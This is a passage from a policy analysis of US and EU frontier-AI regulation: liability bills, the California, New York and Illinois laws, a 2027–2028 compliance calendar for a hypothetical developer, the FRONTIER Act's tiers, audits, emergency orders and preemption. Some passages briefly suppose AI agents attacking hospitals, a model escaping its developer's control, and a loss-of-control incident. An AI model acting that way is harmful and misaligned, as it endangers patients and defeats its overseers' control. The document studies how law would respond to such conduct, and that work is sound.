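Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the CLAIM Act on 7 October. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, writes that the act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Grande (2026), in *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*, also reports that a House Democrat released a draft that day to help people harmed by AI systems sue for damages. The hospital in the example is a third party because it had no contract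 with A or C. If the act raised the victims' chance of winning from 40% to 100%, A's expected liability would rise from $40,000 to $100,000, so the precaution, which costs $50,000, would become worth buying. C's expected liability would rise from $800 to $2,000, so C still wouldn't buy it.

Two earlier proposals treat AI as a product. The AI LEAD Act, which Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and let individuals, groups and attorneys general sue in federal court. FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill would establish path for AI harm lawsuits* reports that companies deploying a system could also be liable if they substantially modified it, as C does, or intentionally misused it. The bill's table of contents, published by the Senate Judiciary Committee, lists a title on "unconscionable liability limitations", which could affect contracts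 that put all responsibility on the customer. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argues that the bill would set back American AI and the economy. The article also quotes a standard of failure "to exercise reasonable care", which suggests that part of the bill would work much like negligence law.

Senator Marsha Blackburn's discussion draft of March 2026 is broader. It would allow negligence, strict liability and warranty claims for physical, financial, reputational and psychological harm, and would void contract terms that unreasonably limit liability. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026), if a design was "manifestly unreasonable", claimants would not have to prove that a reasonable alternative existed. Ohm would go further and apply strict liability to AI developers. Victims would then not have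 to prove carelessness, but C would have no more money to pay them.

Congress has passed none of these proposals. Crowell & Moring expects the Congress that meets in January 2027 to focus on cybersecurity after the agent attacks, but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). In September, Republican senators blocked attempts to speed two AI safety bills through the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Democrats will control both chambers of the new Congress, with 56 senators and at least 259 representatives (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). President Trump has repeatedly rejected new AI regulation. If he vetoed a liability bill and every member voted, Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and about 30 Republican representatives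 to override him.

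## Fitting state, federal and European rules together

From January 2027, developer A will answer to authorities in three American states and the European Union, and will often send them the same information on different dates. Suppose A has signed the EU's Code of Practice and will release its next frontier model on 1 June 2027.

### One calendar for 2027 and 2028

| Date | What A must do | Under whose rules |
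|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | File a disclosure statement and pay its share of the costs | New York, Illinois |
| 1 January 2027 | Have a framework that describes in detail how it handles each required matter | New York |
| Spring 2027 | Notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that the new model will pass 10^25 operations | EU |
| By 1 June 2027 | Publish a transparency report on the new model | California, New York, Illinois |
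| By 1 June 2027 | Finish a full risk assessment, then repeat it at least every six months | EU Code |
| 2 August 2027 | Bring any model it released in the EU before August 2025 into line with the AI Act | EU |
| 1 January 2028 | Publish a framework, have an auditor in place and renew its disclosure statement | Illinois |
| Every March | Review the framework | California, New York; Illinois from 2028 |
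| End of each quarter | Send a summary of risks from internal use | California, New York, Illinois |

The quarterly dates follow California's default schedule, which A should be able to use in the other two states. A doesn't have to renew its New York statement until January 2029.

Deadlines for reporting incidents differ by jurisdiction. Suppose A discovers on 1 March 2027 that an intruder has altered its model's weights and that a hospital using the model has given a patient a harmful dose. A must report to New York and Illinois by 4 March, to the EU's AI Office probably by 6 March, and to California by 16 March. If more patients are in imminent danger, A must also alert a suitable authority by 2 March.

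A could write one short account and send it to everyone by 4 March. Only the EU Code would then require follow-up reports.

### Where one document is enough

A can use one framework for all three states if it writes it to New York's standard, which requires the most detail. It can also use one system card as the transparency report and send the same quarterly summary to three offices. This works because Illinois borrowed many of its core duties from the other two states, as Latham & Watkins note.

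The EU requires a fuller framework because systemic risk is wider than catastrophic risk, but A can publish one text as both its American framework and its European summary. The other states have no equivalent of the Illinois audit. A also needs to word its notices to staff in Chicago and San Francisco differently, because the law protects Chicago employees when they report some dangers that San Francisco employees could not safely report.

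The extra work for A is therefore modest at present. Apart from the audit, it is mostly sending copies to more addresses and meeting the shortest deadline.

### How California's law makes room for federal rules

The California Legislature gave the Office of Emergency Services a way to avoid duplicate incident reports. The office may designate, by regulation, a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting requirements are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. The federal rule can qualify even if it doesn't require developers to report to California. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal rule instead, and if it breaks that rule, it also breaks SB 53.

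This arrangement covers only incident reports, so A couldn't substitute a federal framework requirement for California's. McGuireWoods (2025) describes SB 53 more generally as leaving room to align with future federal standards.

SB 53 also does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts it. This would be true even without this provision, because the US Constitution makes valid federal law override conflicting state law. Under the words "to the extent", a federal statute on incident reports alone would leave the rest of SB 53 in force.

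### The federal effort to stop state AI laws

In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to block state AI regulation before writing any federal rules to replace it. The original version of their tax and spending bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, contained a ten-year moratorium. Hung (2026) points out that this also threatened local rules, such as an ordinance in Portland. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium on 1 July 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

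President Trump then turned to executive action, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order directed the Attorney General to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. It also cut off some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws. In a legislative framework published on 20 March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

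None of this repealed a state law. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues that the president has no authority to eliminate state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that EPIC made the same objection to the Federal Trade Commission, which in July had proposed a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's AI Act would be "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. Butler is right about the order, because the president needs authority from Congress or the Constitution to displace state law.

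Federal pressure can still work without a court ruling. The Justice Department and xAI both sued over Colorado's AI Act, and in May 2026 the state replaced the act with a weaker law before any judge had decided the cases. The suits may not have been the reason, but the state no longer had to defend the original act.

Utah is a clearer example. State Representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican, proposed a frontier AI bill, HB 286, with the same compute and revenue thresholds as California's. It would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents to the state within 15 days, and it would have allowed whistleblowers to sue. Companies whose chatbots had a million monthly users and were likely to attract minors would also have needed a child protection plan.

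On 12 February 2026 a White House office wrote to the Utah Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). In June Fiefia defeated a sitting state senator in a Republican primary with 69.5% of the vote. Fiefia plans to bring the bill back in 2027.

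### The Great American AI Act draft

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a different kind of proposal, the draft Great American AI Act. It would have combined federal duties for frontier developers with a three-year ban on state laws about AI development. The draft was 269 pages long and had four more sponsors from both parties, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). According to the Institute for Law & AI, it would also have protected whistleblowers and authorised $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which would have run the system of outside verifiers.

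The ban extended beyond catastrophic risk. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that, according to Trahan's office, the ban would displace a California law that makes AI companies publish summaries of their training data. On 16 June, 203 lawmakers from 42 states warned that the industry would use the clause in court to strike down state measures. Some conservatives also opposed the ban, including Representative Chip Roy of Texas, who called preemption a "non-starter".

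### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan replaced the draft with a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). They introduced it on 23 July, as the legislative record in LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows. Crowell & Moring gives June, and Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026) gives a Tuesday, which would be 21 July. The bill's printed text has a time stamp of 22 July, so the sponsors can't have introduced that text on 21 July.

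#### Which companies it covers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps the 10^26 compute threshold but sorts developers by revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months.

| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months | Main added duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Transparency and incident reports |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Framework and yearly audit |
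| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuous assessment by a licensed verifier |

With steady revenue of $120 million a year, B would earn $360 million over the period. Once it spent $1 billion on AI, it would need a framework and an audit, which the states don't require of it. The carmaker with $50 billion in sales would face lighter requirements than under state law, because it would stay in the lowest tier until it spent $1 billion on AI. A would earn $6 billion at its present rate, so its tier would depend on its spending.

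The definition of an affiliate has a drafting flaw. It covers only control "through an intermediary", so, read literally, it excludes a parent that controls a developer directly, and the parent's revenue doesn't count. The Commerce Department could raise the thresholds by regulation but couldn't lower them, which would make it harder to respond if dangerous abilities became cheaper to train.

#### Frameworks, audits and verifiers

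A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days, whereas the state laws let each developer decide how demanding its promises are. The yearly audit closely follows the one in Illinois, but the auditor would also have a right of access to the developer's staff and systems.

At least every six months, a licensed verifier would judge whether a very large developer's safeguards were good enough. The bill defines protection as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. That standard could permit a lot of danger if a verifier just multiplied probabilities by dollars. A 1% yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster has an expected cost of $10 billion a year, so a model worth $20 billion a year to society would pass.

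The developer must respond to the verifier's recommendations within 14 days, but the bill doesn't expressly require it to carry them out. The Commerce Department might add that requirement by regulation. Without it, a company could receive a bad report and release the model anyway, unless the danger was serious enough for an emergency order.

#### Incidents and penalties

The federal definition of a critical safety incident drops the injury requirement for stolen weights and loss of control. A developer would have 72 hours to report either, or 24 hours if lives were in imminent danger. The Hugging Face attack would very probably have been reportable as a loss of control.

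Penalties could reach $1 million per violation, with each day counted as a separate violation, so a seven-day lapse at A could cost $7 million. Unlike California's penalties, they would also apply to B. State attorneys general who opted in could receive reports and bring their own cases. But a federal lawsuit over the same violation would put a state's case on hold, and a binding settlement could end it. An administration that disliked a state's lawsuit could therefore take over the matter by filing its own.

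The bill is weaker than SB 53 in other ways. Its ban on false statements covers only transparency reports, whereas California's also covers blog posts and interviews. The federal ban applies only if the developer knew that a statement was inaccurate. The bill also doesn't protect whistleblowers. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, an analysis of the bill, calls the omission odd, because employees could lose their jobs for using the new federal reporting channel.

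#### Emergency orders

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". Suppose A's agents start attacking hospitals on 1 March 2028, and the Secretary issues a provisional order that day. The order takes effect as soon as A receives it. In an emergency this urgent, the Secretary doesn't have to give A the usual notice and chance to fix the problem first.

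A has until 11 March to request a hearing within the department, which must decide within 30 days. The provisional order lapses no later than 15 April. If the Secretary issues a final order on 12 April, it lasts until 11 July, and the Secretary can renew it only after making a new finding. A could face penalties of $10 million a day for breaking either order, and anyone who wilfully breaks one could go to prison for up to ten years.

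A shutdown could last about six weeks before any judge considered whether the order was justified, because courts generally couldn't review a provisional order until a final one existed. The trigger is also loosely defined. The bill describes an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", but a catastrophic risk is already only a possibility of harm. An official could therefore argue that a dangerous model presents an imminent catastrophic risk even when no attack is near.

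An order would also apply to altered and distilled versions of the model. But it would bind only A, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly acted together with them. If C had independently downloaded the weights, it could keep using its copy.

### Anthropic's alternative

Anthropic's draft bill also gives the Commerce Department the leading role, but the department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt a model. No other federal agency could suspend one. To justify a halt, the risk would have to be near-term and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, and it would have to meet the same thresholds for deaths and damage as in SB 53. Baker Botts also reports that the bill would protect whistleblowers and override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Anthropic has not published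 the draft.

Requiring the government to go to court first protects a developer from an official who acts on weak evidence or wants to punish the company for something else. Anthropic would benefit from that protection, as would its competitors. The requirement would also slow the government's response. Judges can issue urgent orders within hours, but the government would first have to assemble technical evidence, and an attack like the one on Hugging Face could be over by then.

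A better arrangement would let the Secretary stop a model immediately but require a judge to review the order within a few days. Officials could then act during an attack without first winning a court case, and a mistaken shutdown would be short.

### What section 9(b) would do to state laws

Section 9(b) of the FRONTIER Act would stop states from adopting or enforcing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. States could still apply general laws, protect minors, and regulate how businesses and individuals use AI. California's lawsuit against OpenAI relies on general law, so it could probably continue.

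The word "new" is ambiguous. It could mean obligations that a state creates after the federal act passes, which would spare SB 53. But the sponsors aimed the clause at the California, New York and Illinois laws, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Congress should settle this in the text, because otherwise A's lawyers and three attorneys general would have to litigate it.

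The ban also applies to more developers than the bill's own duties do, because it has no compute threshold. A state therefore couldn't make C publish whether its fine-tuning had removed a model's safeguards, even though the bill doesn't require C to publish this either. The state could probably still require C to run the test.

Section 9 also creates a timing problem because it has no delayed start. If the bill became law on 1 July 2027 and displaced the existing state laws, A would be free of the state duties in those three areas that day. Its federal framework and audit wouldn't be due until 1 July 2028, and the department would have until 28 December 2027 to set up incident reporting. Each state rule should remain in force until the federal duty that replaces it begins.

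Preemption under H.R. 9925 would be permanent, whereas the June draft had a three-year clause. At a panel on 1 December, Fiefia criticised that clause. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, calls the legislation containing it the Frontier AI Act.

### Trahan's move to a federal floor

On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a revised bill with floor preemption, meaning the federal act would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. By 29 November she had not released the full text. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that the revision would also widen incident reporting and require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him.

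The table assumes that section 9(b) covers existing laws and that the rest of the bill stays as it was in July.

| State rule | July text | Floor preemption |
|---|---|---|
| California's 15-day deadline for incident reports | Falls | Falls, because 72 hours is stricter |
| The 48-hour deadline that California agencies have proposed | Falls | Survives |
| Illinois's yearly audit | Falls | Unclear, because the federal audit is very similar |
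| SB 53's protection for employees | Probably survives, because it doesn't regulate disclosure by the developer | Probably survives |
| Child protection plans like those in Utah's bill | Survive | Survive |

Someone would have to decide which law is more protective. Suppose a state gave developers 15 days to report but covered many more kinds of incident than the federal act, making its rule weaker on speed but stronger on coverage. The new text should require a provision-by-provision comparison and name the official or court that makes it. Otherwise, a floor could lead to years of litigation.

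### One rulebook or many

Supporters of preemption want companies to follow a single national standard. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, warned at the December panel that states could define AI products differently and that compliance costs would hurt smaller businesses most. His organisation counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. It estimates that preemption would improve federal finances by about $600 billion through 2035, but $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue that depends on its economist's assumption of faster AI adoption.

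Those totals include laws on many other uses of AI. Only three states have frontier laws, and A can meet most of their requirements with the same documents, so the estimate is poor evidence about the cost of frontier rules. These duties also don't apply to small businesses. The argument would become stronger if states began to require different verifiers, tests or limits on self-improvement, because A can't easily train one model under four sets of technical limits.

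A better argument is that federal agencies know more than states about weapons and foreign intelligence services, and that a catastrophe wouldn't stop at a state border. Even Fiefia thinks the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines, while states keep authority over matters such as children's safety, deepfakes and fraud.

Opponents answer that states acted while Congress did not. Fiefia calls the states "laboratories of democracy", and the FRONTIER Act supports his point. Its sponsors took much of their framework and incident rules from California, the 72-hour deadline from New York and Illinois, and the audit from Illinois. If the 2025 moratorium had passed, Congress would have had fewer tested provisions to copy.

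The other fear is that Congress would set a weak standard and leave it unchanged for years. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a watchdog group, told the Washington Examiner that the June draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". Under a ceiling, if Congress defined incidents too narrowly, as California did, no state could fix the mistake. Butler wants Congress to match the strongest state protections instead, and says ordinary legal rules could then resolve direct conflicts.

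A federal minimum that states can exceed is the better choice for disclosure and incident reports, because stricter state rules cost companies little and may show what works. Congress could remove most of the duplication by letting one federal filing satisfy every state that requires nothing more, as California's law already allows for incidents. The case for national control is stronger for emergency shutdowns and technical limits on training, since conflicting orders from several states could be impossible to follow.

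None of these proposals would change what A owes the European Union. Even under complete federal preemption it would still have two rulebooks.

### After the November elections

The elections gave Democrats control of both chambers of Congress from January 2027, so a federal bill that sets minimum standards and lets states go further now has better prospects than one that bars stricter state rules. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, Crowell & Moring reports. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, won a seat in the House and wants federal safety standards with independent verification and fines.

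The present Congress ends on 3 January, and any bill it hasn't passed lapses. H.R. 9925 would then have to start again under a new number. Most bills need 60 votes to get through the Senate, so the 56 Democrats would need at least four Republicans. *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) argued in June, before the election, that overriding state laws would require a bipartisan compromise even with all three branches of the federal government involved.

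President Trump could veto the result. He demanded "one Federal Standard" in November 2025, and a floor would let states keep adding stricter ones.

Democrats haven't agreed on an approach either. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists, and Representative Ted Lieu would require developers to be able to shut their systems down. Hakeem Jeffries, who is likely to become Speaker of the House, declined in October to rule out a special committee on AI, but some incoming committee leaders oppose one because it could take work from their committees.

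States may act sooner. Democrats will hold 30 governorships, and they won full control of six more state governments. They also gained the attorney general's office in five states, including Texas. California has its November recommendations to consider, and Utah may debate Fiefia's bill again. A developer should plan to follow the state calendar through 2027, since no federal law yet replaces any part of it.
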